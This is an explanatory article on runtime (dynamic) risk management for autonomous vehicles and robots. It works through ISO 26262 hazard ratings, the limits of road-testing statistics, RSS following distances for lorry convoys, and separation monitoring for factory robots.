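# Dynamic risk management for autonomous systems: moving safety assurance from design time to runtime

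## How the safety of a machine is assured before it is deployed

In dynamic risk management, part of the safety work for an autonomous machine takes place at runtime, while the machine is operating. A driverless car or a warehouse robot estimates how dangerous its situation is and what its components can still be relied on to do, then adjusts its speed, distance or task within rules that engineers approved beforehand. The approach builds on an older discipline in which engineers settle nearly everything at design time, before the system is released.

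Before releasing a product, engineers work out what could go wrong, decide how carefully each danger must be handled, design protection against it and gather evidence that the protection works. Their main reference for the electronics in road vehicles is ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which adapts the general industrial standard IEC 61508. Automatic braking is a good example to follow through the process because it can hurt people both by failing to brake for an obstacle and by braking hard when there is none.

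### From the function to its hazards

Engineers start by describing what the function does, which components take part, and under what conditions it operates. Those conditions (road types, weather, speeds) make up the operational design domain, or ODD. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) gives an example close to BMW's first Level 3 system. A Level 3 system drives the car in some conditions while the driver looks elsewhere but stays ready to take over. The example's ODD covers traffic jams on German motorways at up to 60 km/h, by day, by night and in tunnels. The driver has to take the wheel in rain and at construction sites, which are outside the ODD.

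The next step is to search for hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some situations; a car that brakes by itself on an empty road is in a hazardous state even though nobody gets hurt. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, written for the US road safety agency NHTSA, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) searched for hazards in an ordinary hydraulic brake with electronic control, the equipment that turns an automatic braking request into pressure at the wheels. They listed 23 functions of the brake and applied seven guidewords to each, such as "loss of function", "more than intended" and "not requested". This produced 171 malfunctions, of which 159 could lead to a hazard. They then worked out when each command that the controller or the driver can issue would be unsafe. From the two analyses they identified nine vehicle-level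 hazards, including unintended deceleration and insufficient deceleration.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Some hazards need more effort than others, and engineers sort them in the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Risk here means the probability of harm combined with its severity. In ISO 26262 it has three factors, which engineers estimate for a hazard in a particular driving situation.

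Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure is how likely the car is to be in that situation, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability, for instance a situation that takes up more than a tenth of driving time). Controllability is how well the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time, from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) takes an average driver in suitable condition with standard training as the standard for a driver's reaction.

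A table in the standard assigns each combination an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). Safety integrity means how rigorously people must develop a safety function, given the risk it has to control. Combinations below A are labelled QM, for quality management, which means ordinary good development practice is enough. The level can be found by adding the three class numbers. A total of ten gives D, nine C, eight B and seven A, while a lower total, or a zero in any of the three, gives no ASIL. For example, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) places an airbag that fires unprompted at D, failed brake lights at B and the loss of both rear lights at A.

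The hazard of a car braking hard by itself is rated differently in a car park and on a motorway. In the car park, the car behind is moving at walking pace. A bump might bruise someone (S1), people park on almost every trip (E4), and the driver behind can easily stop (C1). On the motorway, in dense traffic at 120 km/h, a collision from behind can kill (S3), such traffic is common (E4), and the driver behind has hardly any time to react (C3).

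| The car brakes hard by itself | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a car park | S1 | E4 | C1 | 6 | QM |
| On a busy motorway | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |

The car-park scores are illustrative and, if anything, too high. In *A simulation-based methodology for aiding advanced driver assistance systems hazard analysis*, Sini and Violante (2020) base severity on impact speed and rate a rear-end collision below 21 km/h as S0. The motorway row agrees with Becker and colleagues, who rated unintended deceleration at ASIL D. The standard assigns ASIL D only to the combination of S3, E4 and C3, so their worst situation must have had those scores.

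Each hazard gets the highest level that any situation produced. Becker and colleagues drew up 201 driving situations from six variables, such as speed, road surface and the presence of pedestrians. The braking controller therefore has to meet ASIL D everywhere, including in the car park, where the same failure would rate QM. The level can't vary by situation because the car has one controller running one program, and nobody can develop that program more rigorously for the motorway than for the car park.

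Deciding which situations count is partly a matter of judgement. Sini and Violante rated the opposite failure, in which the system does not brake, by disabling the function in a simulator and running twelve standard test drives in which the driver does not brake either. Seven drives were rated B, one A and three QM. The remaining drive was rated D because a car only 12 m ahead braked hard and the crash came a second later at a relative speed of 41 km/h. They excluded this case as predictable misuse, reasoning that a driver who keeps so short a gap is overriding the system with the accelerator, and gave the safety goal ASIL B.

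Severity, exposure and controllability all describe what follows once the function has failed. How often it fails is a separate quantity, and the integrity level exists to hold that quantity down. Werling and colleagues make the connection explicit for short-lived situations:

rate of injury = rate of the situation × probability of failure in it × probability of a collision × probability of injury

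In one example, a car is stopped partly in the lane and comes into view when the vehicle in front steers around it. Suppose this happens once in 50 hours of driving, a collision is certain without a reaction, and one collision in ten is fatal. A system that never reacted would then cause 0.02 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 fatal injuries per hour. If the designers allow one fatal injury per billion hours from this situation, the system may fail in at most one encounter in two million. The figures are invented for clarity. The first term corresponds to the exposure class, the third to controllability and the last to severity. Under ISO 26262, engineers have to use these classes instead of such figures, and here E2, C3 and S3 give ASIL B.

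### From the safety goal to the release

The HARA ends in safety goals, which are the top-level safety requirements. The goal for the hazard in the table is "Prevent unintended vehicle deceleration under all vehicle operating conditions", and it is rated ASIL D. Some manufacturers add a threshold, such as 0.2 g, for what counts as unintended. Becker and colleagues derived 198 safety requirements from eight such goals, including 91 for the brake control module. The requirements inherit their integrity levels from the goals.

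The architecture is the plan by which the components together meet those requirements. A cheap device is a limiter. In a lane-keeping assistant that Werling and colleagues describe, a simple component caps the steering force, so that whatever goes wrong elsewhere the driver can still hold the lane. Designers can cap automatic braking in the same way. Redundancy costs more. The same authors sketch an emergency brake with three separate channels, based on camera, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), which brakes only if at least two of them detect an obstacle. One blind sensor then cannot prevent braking, and one false alarm cannot trigger it. Suppose the three sensors miss no pedestrian, one and two in a trial of 1,000 encounters. The estimated probabilities of a miss are then 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, and if the sensors fail independently the vote fails with probability

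p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

which is about ninety times better than the best single sensor. The gain depends on the word "independently".

Developers then build the parts with the rigour that the ASIL requires. They can calculate hardware failure rates from databases and experience. Werling and colleagues point out that software has no broadly accepted statistical measure of reliability. For software, the ASIL therefore determines which design and test methods the team has to follow.

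Verification checks that the finished parts meet their requirements. ISO uses a V-model as its reference process. The left arm leads down from the vehicle to individual hardware and software components, and the right arm leads back up through tests at each level. To test the goal of preventing unprompted braking, Becker and colleagues proposed driving at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic while testers inject faults. The testers might disturb the control module electromagnetically or put a false signal on the data bus that mimics a braking request. The brake should detect the fault, respond with the appropriate braking, move to a safe state and alert the driver.

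They chose high speed because it is the most critical condition, and similar choices recur throughout the process. Engineers cannot know at design time which conditions a car will meet on a given day, so they make worst-case assumptions, fixing each value to cover the most dangerous condition the car might meet. For instance, when Becker and colleagues rated low-speed city driving, they assessed only heavy pedestrian traffic, since light pedestrian traffic could not produce a higher rating.

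Assumptions and evidence come together in the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification?*, breaks it down into claims about what the system will not do, evidence from analyses, reviews and tests, and the argument that connects them. He writes its logical skeleton as

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

or in words: under the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, the system S satisfies the requirement R. For the brake, R could be the goal against unprompted deceleration. The assumptions would include a competent driver and working steering.

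No such argument brings the risk to zero. The risk that remains after all safety measures is the residual risk, and the release depends on whether it is acceptable. ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", which leaves the figure open. In practice, Becker and colleagues explain, the industry accepts the residual risk of a system that fulfils the standard. Werling and colleagues prefer a number. For each level of injury, the rate with the system active must stay below the rate for human drivers by a safety factor k greater than 1:

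k × λ(system) < λ(human)

If, for example, a billion hours of manual driving led to 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths, the human rate of severe or fatal injuries would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A system required to be safer by a factor of 2 would have to stay below 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, whether from broken parts or from mistakes in design or code. But a car can also hit a pedestrian when its braking system works exactly as built, because its camera cannot pick out a dark coat on a dark road soon enough. ISO 21448, the standard for the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers this kind of harm and calls its cause a functional insufficiency. The same event can have either kind of cause. A car may brake unnecessarily because of a software bug or a flipped bit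 in memory, which ISO 26262 covers, or because its image recognition mistook a shadow for a person, which ISO 21448 covers.

Insufficiencies call for different work, since there may be nothing to repair. Werling and colleagues imagine a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 m with an error of at most one metre along the road. Developers can improve a perception system, but intensive testing will always turn up cases in which it does not meet this requirement, so they have to find out when and how often that happens. ISO 21448 sorts driving situations into known and unknown, safe and unsafe. As Sini and Violante describe it, the aim is to turn unknown unsafe situations into known ones, because engineers can then make them rarer or less harmful. Since engineers will never find all of these situations, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) proposes to continue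 the search until the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating the risk.

### Closed systems with a human in charge

The method has worked well for machines that a human supervises and whose functions and surroundings people can list. The brake that Becker and colleagues studied had 23 functions, and six variables were enough to describe the situations in which it might fail. The driver deals with much of what such a list leaves out, which also reduces what the manufacturer has to prove. In the lane-keeping example of Werling and colleagues, the limiter prevents violent steering and the driver corrects a gentle drift. Such a drift is rated C1 and usually ends up as QM. One drift in 1,000 hours may then be acceptable, and a manufacturer can demonstrate that rate with ordinary road tests.

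Rushby, who draws his examples from airliners, judged in 2008 that accidents had become rare within the conditions that designers had anticipated. This was an expert's assessment rather than a count of accidents. He also wrote that prescribed methods can be very effective in fields that change slowly, because they draw on long experience.

An autonomous machine has no driver to rely on and meets far more situations than anyone can list. But while running, it can measure some of what its designers had to assume, such as whether it is in a car park or on a motorway. Which design-time steps can wait until the machine has made these measurements, and what are the drawbacks of waiting?

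## Which assumptions of that method autonomous systems break

Engineers can settle a machine's behaviour before release only if they know where it will operate, who will supervise it, what it will work with and what counts as a correct output. Schneider, Reich and colleagues argue in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) that current standards give too little guidance for autonomous machines because the standards date from a time when most systems were closed and had little automation. They work at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute that developed much of the runtime approach, so they have a stake in this diagnosis. But BMW encounters several of the same gaps with its framework, which places most safety work at design time.

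### A context too large to list

Each added factor multiplies the number of driving situations that a HARA has to cover. Four types of road, four surface conditions, three light conditions and four densities of traffic make 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations, which a team could still go through by hand. If three other road users are nearby and each might do one of five things, they can behave in 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 ways, which raises the total to 24,000, or to 120,000 with a fourth road user.

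Engineers can skip some of these. Werling and colleagues keep only the parameters that change the consequences of a hazardous behaviour. Rain makes late braking more likely but does not change the consequences of the collision, so they leave it out of the hazard search and account for it later, when they estimate how often the car will brake too late. Even with this shortcut, they know of no search method that could be called complete, including for slow motorway traffic jams.

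Danger often comes from a combination of elements rather than any single one. Wolf (2024), in *Ensuring Safe Autonomy*, describes an off-road vehicle that is climbing a slope when its sensors detect a previously hidden obstacle. The collision avoidance slows the vehicle, which would be right on level ground, but on the slope the vehicle loses traction, starts to slide and may roll over. Hitting the obstacle and recovering later could do less harm, and according to Wolf, expert drivers do this.

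### Nobody to take over

Controllability ratings depend on people noticing a fault and reacting in time. When nobody is driving, only other road users can react, and if they cannot avoid the crash, the rating is C3. Going from C1 to C3 adds two points to the sum, which raises a QM hazard with a total of six to ASIL B and an ASIL B hazard to ASIL D.

Some simple protections work less well without a driver. A steering limiter still allows a gentle drift, which in a driverless car continues until the car itself detects it. Werling and colleagues conclude that from Level 3 upwards, safety depends on every component that detects a dangerous scene or responds to it. Much of it depends on perception, the part whose reliability is hardest to prove.

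At Level 3, a driver remains available to take over, but Schneider and colleagues note that many people doubt this works in practice. The car may not perceive far enough ahead to give the driver time to understand the situation. If a driver needs ten seconds, the car travels 333 m in that time at 120 km/h, and 167 m at 60 km/h, the limit in BMW's system. If the driver does not respond, BMW's system makes a controlled stop in the lane, so the car has to be able to reach safety without help anyway.

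### Partners that meet in operation

A conventional safety case covers one finished system whose parts the manufacturer knows. Two lorries from different makers that form a convoy on a motorway become a system that nobody assembled or tested beforehand. To follow closely, the rear lorry needs data on how hard the front one can brake and how soon it will signal that it is braking. The front lorry's braking ability depends on its load, tyres and brakes that day. Testing every pairing in advance would be impractical because twenty models already give 20 × 19 = 380 combinations of leader and follower, before counting different loads, worn brakes or next year's models.

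Schneider and colleagues see the partner's unknown safety properties as the main obstacle, because they make it impossible to establish what the two machines can guarantee together. One proposed remedy is for machines to exchange certificates when they meet. The radio link is a smaller problem, since engineers can usually design around its known weaknesses. For cars, the problem of unknown partners still lies mostly in the future, because manufacturers use connectivity mainly for entertainment and convenience.

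### Perception without a complete specification

Engineers can easily check a finished part against a brake pressure requirement, but nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like to a camera, so developers train a neural network on examples. As a result, according to Schneider and colleagues, there is no sound and complete specification (one that demands nothing wrong and omits nothing necessary) and no adequate way to analyse the trained model. Training also assumes that the world will resemble the examples. *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation, reports that this assumption often fails after deployment, when the network receives inputs unlike its training data.

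ISO 26262 expects developers to resolve every error they identify. Werling and colleagues consider this unsuitable for perception, where rare failures always remain.

It is hard to list everything a road closure can look like, even though the rule "Do not drive into a closed construction zone" is easy to write. In the Phoenix area, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. The second possibility resembles Wolf's slope, where a sensible reaction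 to one danger created another.

### Why road testing cannot fill the gap

If analysis leaves gaps, a manufacturer might simply drive until the record is convincing. Werling and colleagues call this the "approval trap", because it takes a large fleet and many years. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how many miles it would take. If the probability of a death in any one mile is F, the probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than F, this probability must have fallen to 1 − C, which gives

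n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

Motor vehicle crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. With C = 0.95, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is the easiest version of the test because it assumes that nobody dies and shows only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. More miles would be required if someone died during the test, or to show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Testing the injury rate would require far fewer miles because injuries are more common than deaths.

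| What the miles have to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, given no such event | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million |

A commercial service can now drive such distances, but only after its release. Waymo puts its total at 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. About 50 million of these came in the last quarter, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, so the total must have passed 275 million soon afterwards. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. These are the company's own figures, but an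 independent study by IIHS, a research institute of the American car insurers, had a similar result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

Clubic notes that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The Arizona Daily Star article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell onto the road and died after another car hit him. The human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison would probably count this one. With one death, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles.

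Changing the software weakens the evidence further, because the earlier miles were driven by a different version. If a company replaced its driving software every quarter and disregarded all earlier results, fifty million miles without a death would show only that the death rate is below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate. This is the harshest reading, since most updates change little and older miles keep some of their value. A large total is also weak evidence about conditions that contributed few of the miles. Waymo (2026) argues that its safety performance stayed robust while its operating environment changed substantially, for instance with the addition of airport trips, but its crash comparison covers surface streets and excludes freeways, where the construction-zone fault appeared.

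### What a machine can find out while it runs

An autonomous system can measure some of what its designers do not know in advance. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a car calculates its speed from the rotation of its wheels, which requires their exact diameter. The car has only a rough value just after starting and narrows it down with measurements as it drives. Road friction and a partner vehicle's braking ability are similar, because each has a definite value at a given moment that a sensor or a message could supply. A designer who has to fix these values beforehand must allow for ice and worn brakes on every trip.

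Other things stay uncertain however much the machine measures, but engineers can bound them. No sensor can measure whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step into the road, but if nobody runs faster than, say, 8 m/s, the pedestrian will be at most 8 m from the kerb a second later. Engineers can also use tests to bound how often a camera misses people. Information gathered at runtime may tighten a bound, for example when the pedestrian is behind a railing, but someone still has to choose the bound and justify it before release.

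Designers give the machine no sensor, variable or rule for dangers that nobody thought of. A monitor might detect that a camera image is unlike the training data, but this does not identify the danger or the right response. Stopping is the usual precaution, but on Wolf's slope, braking put the vehicle at risk. Moving assurance to runtime therefore helps only with the unknowns that a machine can measure.

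### Whether a narrower domain would do

On a fenced site with fixed routes, the right approach is probably to restrict the ODD until the established method works again, then add test scenarios and improve the simulation. The operator of a container yard decides who may enter, which vehicles run there, how fast they go and what they drive on. Engineers can list the situations the vehicles will meet, and every machine can be a model that has been tested with the others. A laser scanner can stop a vehicle for anything in its path without recognising what it is. The absence of a driver also matters less, because a slow vehicle on level ground can nearly always stop safely.

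Restricting what a system does also helps to some extent on public roads. BMW obtained approval for its system by limiting it to motorway traffic jams and combining redundancy with simulation, which greatly reduced the driving needed. If the sensors in the three-sensor emergency brake example fail independently, 1,000 recorded encounters support an estimate that would otherwise take about 100,000 trials of the whole brake. Designers can also leave out a function that would need an unrealistically low failure rate, as Werling and colleagues recommend in an example about automatic lane changes.

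A car has to recognise the edge of its domain while driving. An ODD that excludes rain and construction sites protects people only if the car detects them, so even the narrow system depends on runtime checks. A ban on construction zones would not have stopped Waymo cars that failed to recognise one. In May Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities, the Arizona Daily Star reported. A car needs little more than a map to obey that restriction, but the restriction rules out whole freeways because parts of them are under repair. According to Quartz (2026), the lasting remedy includes new software, which again raises the question of how much evidence the miles driven on the old software provide.

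A narrower domain can also raise the standard the system has to meet. Werling and colleagues compare the system with human drivers in the same conditions, so the permitted accident rate is lower where people have fewer accidents.

More scenarios and better simulation help with situations that people have thought to include. Wolf gives the example of a car that follows another at an approved distance. The car in front swerves around a broken-down truck at the last moment, leaving the follower too little room to brake. Engineers can add this case now that somebody has described it, but Wolf argues that specifications will always be incomplete because circumstances and technology keep changing. He is right, though his argument also counts against runtime assurance, since a machine cannot monitor for a hazard that nobody has specified.

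The stronger argument for runtime assurance is that known conditions vary even within a narrow domain. The road in a fenced yard may be dry or icy, and the same vehicle may be empty or fully loaded. If its designers have to choose a single braking distance, it must be the one for a loaded vehicle on ice, and the vehicle will keep that distance on dry days too.

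## What worst-case assumptions cost, worked through on a following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, makes it possible to calculate how much space or speed a car gives up by keeping a fixed worst-case distance. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) requires that an automated car never cause an accident. It does not require the car to avoid every accident, because no car can: one in a middle lane is helpless if the cars beside it steer into it. On a straight lane, the rule means keeping enough distance to stop if the vehicle in front brakes abruptly.

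### The formula, term by term

Suppose the leader L brakes as hard as anyone can reasonably expect, and the follower F needs a reaction time ρ before it brakes. In that time the follower keeps going and, at worst, is still accelerating at a rate a. It covers vF·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches the speed vF + ρ·a. It then brakes at bF, the deceleration it can guarantee, and needs another (vF + ρ·a)²/(2·bF) to stop. Meanwhile the leader, braking at bL, travels vL²/(2·bL) before it stands still. The gap has to make up the difference:

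d = vF·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (vF + ρ·a)²/(2·bF) − vL²/(2·bL)

or zero if the result is negative. Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, apply the formula to a convoy of two lorries. The leading driver's own reaction time does not appear, because nothing changes until that lorry starts to brake. The safe distance does change with the road surface, with the quality of the radio link (which affects ρ) and with the mass of the vehicles, which for lorries varies a great deal.

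The proof assumes that the follower brakes more weakly than the leader. The gap is then smallest either at the start or once both have stopped, so comparing the stopping points is enough. If the follower brakes harder than the leader, that comparison may not be enough. Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, give the example of a vehicle at 30 m/s that is 20 m behind one at 20 m/s. The leader brakes at 3 m/s², and the follower brakes at 10 m/s² after one second. The follower's calculated stopping point is well short of the leader's, and the formula (with a = 0) requires a gap of only 8 m, yet the two collide after 1.8 seconds while both are still moving. A system that inserts measured values into the formula therefore also has to check that the follower brakes more weakly than the leader.

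### Four distances for the same two lorries

The following figures are illustrative. Both lorries drive at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and a is 2 m/s².

| Basis for the distance | ρ | bF | bL | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case fixed at design time | 1 s | 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 108 m |
| The same wet road for both lorries | 1 s | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 69 m |
| Values known at runtime | 0.3 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 23 m |
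| As above, but the reported load is wrong | 0.3 s | 4 m/s² in reality | 8 m/s² | 50 m, while the system keeps 23 m |

With the fixed worst case, the follower covers 26 m while reacting and 121.5 m while braking, and the leader needs 39 m to stop, so the follower must stay 108 m behind. If every lorry is 17 m long and keeps this distance, a lane carries 720 lorries an hour. With a gap of 23 m, it would carry 2,250. The operator could instead shorten the gap by reducing speed, but under the same assumptions a gap of 50 m is safe only up to about 15 m/s, or 54 km/h.

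Part of the extra distance comes from combining conditions that cannot occur together. The designers paired a follower that brakes weakly on a wet road with a leader that brakes hard on a dry one. On the same wet road, the leader might brake at only 4 m/s², which reduces the required distance to 69 m. Engineers can make this reduction at design time, without any sensor. On a dry road, with the follower braking at 6 m/s², the leader at 8 m/s² and the same slow reaction, the lorries need 48 m, so a fixed distance of 69 m covers both kinds of weather. But this holds only if the wet road causes the weak braking. On a dry road, a full lorry with worn brakes could brake at 3 m/s² while an empty one with new brakes ahead of it brakes at 8 m/s², and they would then need the full 108 m.

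To go below 69 m, the system needs more information about the current trip. This includes the leader's braking limit, which the leader has to supply, for instance in a certificate. If the road is dry, the follower can brake at 6 m/s² with its current load, and a good radio link cuts the reaction time to 0.3 seconds, the safe distance falls to 23 m. The quicker reaction accounts for slightly more than half of the 46 m saved, and the dry road for the rest.

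Now suppose the follower's records give its mass as 20 tonnes, but it weighs 30. With the same braking force, it slows at 4 m/s² instead of 6, so it needs a gap of 50 m but keeps only 23 m. If the leader brakes fully, the lorries collide three seconds later. By then the leader has almost stopped and the follower is still doing nearly 15 m/s, so the closing speed is about 14 m/s (50 km/h). At the fixed distance of 108 m, the follower would have stopped with 58 m to spare, despite the wrong record. The runtime distance is right on most days, but its errors can kill, whereas the fixed distance is too cautious on most days but only wastes road space.

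### Buying safety back with a margin

Designers can guard against such errors by having the system use a lower braking value than it estimates. In the example, the system estimates 6 m/s² but the true value is 4 m/s².

| Braking value used in the formula | Distance kept | Result if the leader brakes fully |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² (no margin) | 23 m | Collision at 14 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | 34 m | Collision at 11 m/s |
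| 4 m/s² | 50 m | The follower stops just in time |

A margin of one third adds 27 m to the following distance here. The lorries still follow each other at less than half the fixed worst-case distance, and 19 m closer than the wet-road rule would allow.

The margin needed depends on the kind of error it has to cover. If a load sensor makes the braking estimate uncertain by 5%, the formula must use 5.7 m/s² instead of 6, which adds only 3 m to the distance. But a margin sized for sensor noise would not cover a record that is wrong by ten tonnes. A second source, such as an estimate of the mass from how quickly the lorry accelerates for a given engine force, might protect against that error while adding less distance than a larger margin would.

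Errors this large in the recorded load also have to be rare. Suppose a leader brakes fully once in 10,000 hours and the load is this wrong on one trip in 1,000. Without a margin, that gives one collision in ten million hours. If the designers allow one collision in a billion hours, the load can be this wrong on only one trip in 100,000. Reich and colleagues rate the hazard of too short a distance in their convoy at ASIL D. The load figure was once used mainly for freight papers, but it now helps determine that distance, so it has to meet far stricter requirements.

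### How close people drive

RSS has no purely physical worst case either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the lead car's hardest braking as an upper bound on reasonable behaviour and leave the values to regulation, adding that they could differ for wet roads, ice and snow. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) notes that drivers do not expect the car in front to brake like a race car, and that allowing for such braking would be safe but not very useful and would worsen traffic flow. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* lists values for RSS software as suggestions that anyone may change.

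One way to choose the values is to follow custom. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) chooses them so that the result roughly matches a German rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h. With a reaction time of 0.6 seconds, an acceleration of 5 m/s² and braking of 6 and 8 m/s², the formula gives 48 m at 100 km/h, compared with 50 m under the rule of thumb.

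Many drivers follow more closely than that. Wolf cites Naumann, Wirth and colleagues' 2021 analysis of RSS parameters on German motorways as evidence that ordinary driving often counts as unsafe even though few accidents result. How often it counts as unsafe depends heavily on the traffic and the values chosen. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) assumed a reaction time of one second and found that drivers in recorded German merging traffic were too close about 8% of the time. About a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind.

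Althoff and Lösch found a much higher figure for American traffic. They used camera recordings of 6,101 vehicles on a 640 m stretch of US Highway 101 during a morning rush hour in June 2005, and of 2,442 vehicles on a boulevard. They calculated each vehicle's safe distance every tenth of a second, first with a human reaction time of two seconds and then with a machine reaction time of 0.3 seconds, assuming the machine drove exactly as the human did. They left out gaps of more than five times the safe distance.

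| Share of gaps that were too short | Human, 2 s | Machine, 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, following in lane | 61.0% | 1.1% |
| Boulevard, following in lane | 51.6% | 3.3% |
| Highway, just after another vehicle merged | 78.6% | 14.1% |
| Boulevard, just after another vehicle merged | 48.3% | 10.6% |

The result changes little if the machine needs 0.2 or 0.4 seconds to react. It suggests that automated cars could keep a safe distance and still fit into dense traffic if every vehicle can brake at 8 m/s² and the machine tracks its surroundings perfectly, as Althoff and Lösch assumed. With equal braking and equal speeds, the safe distance is speed times reaction time, which is 7.5 m at 25 m/s. If the follower can guarantee only 6 m/s², it needs another 13 m. The study therefore measures the benefit of a fast reaction but leaves out the difference in braking that matters so much for the lorries.

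The small number of accidents does not prove that the RSS distance is excessive. A short gap leads to a crash only if the leader brakes hard, which is rare, so drivers can keep short gaps for years without crashing. They also look past the car in front and slow down early when they see brake lights ahead, which the formula does not account for. Some drivers do crash, and *Distance-Related Behaviour on Motorways*, from the German insurers' accident research group UDV, gives a rise in accidents caused by insufficient distance as one reason for the study.

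### Robots that slow down as a person approaches

Factories already use a similar calculation at runtime. Under speed and separation monitoring, a working mode described in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, a robot must be able to stop before a person reaches it. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the required distance as

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Here Sh is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops, Sr is how far the robot moves while reacting, and Ss is how far it moves while stopping. C allows for a body part that enters the monitored area before the sensor responds, and Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The default walking speed is 1.6 m/s.

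Suppose a robot arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then stops in 0.5 seconds. In that time, the person could walk 0.96 m and the arm would move 0.35 m. With 0.2 m added for intrusion and measurement errors, the required separation is 1.5 m. At a quarter of the speed and the same deceleration, the arm stops sooner and 0.6 m is enough. A robot that measures its distance to the person can therefore slow down and keep working where one with a fixed boundary would have to stop.

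Engineers can calculate S continuously or fix it for the worst case. *Safe physical HRI* fixed it, using the highest speed the robot had reached in free movement. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common intermediate approach, in which a laser scanner monitors an inner and an outer field. The robot runs at full speed while the outer field is clear, slows proportionally as a person approaches, and stops when the person enters the inner field. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), robots can keep working about 0.2 m from a person when the system continuously measures the person's position and calculates everywhere the person and the robot could move next.

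The person's speed is harder to use. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) notes that the method allows using it but that factories typically do not monitor it. If the person in the example is standing still, using their measured speed of zero would reduce the distance at full robot speed from 1.5 m to 0.55 m. But the person may start walking during the 0.6 seconds the robot needs to stop, which would make the measurement out of date. Designers therefore still need an upper bound on how fast the person might move.

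Veo, which sells a monitoring system of this kind, estimates that in a work cell with pallet racks its system would stop the robot when a person is 1.3 m away, compared with 3.9 m for traditional sensors. The robot keeps working while the person walks the extra 2.6 m in each direction, which saves about four seconds per visit. If a one-minute cycle includes one visit, that is 7% of the cycle time. This is a vendor's calculation for one layout, and it is a poor guide to the gain in cells that people enter rarely.

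### Speed or lower risk

The same knowledge can be used to shorten the distance or to make the old distance safer. If the lorries with the fast reaction kept 69 m instead of 23 m, they would avoid a collision even if the follower braked at only 3.3 m/s². Most proponents have the first use in mind. Schneider and colleagues name better performance as the main goal of dynamic risk management. Fraunhofer says a joint project with the University of York is meant to let vehicles drive both faster and more safely, but gives no figures for either gain. It also reports that Hitachi plans to use the approach in driverless forklifts.

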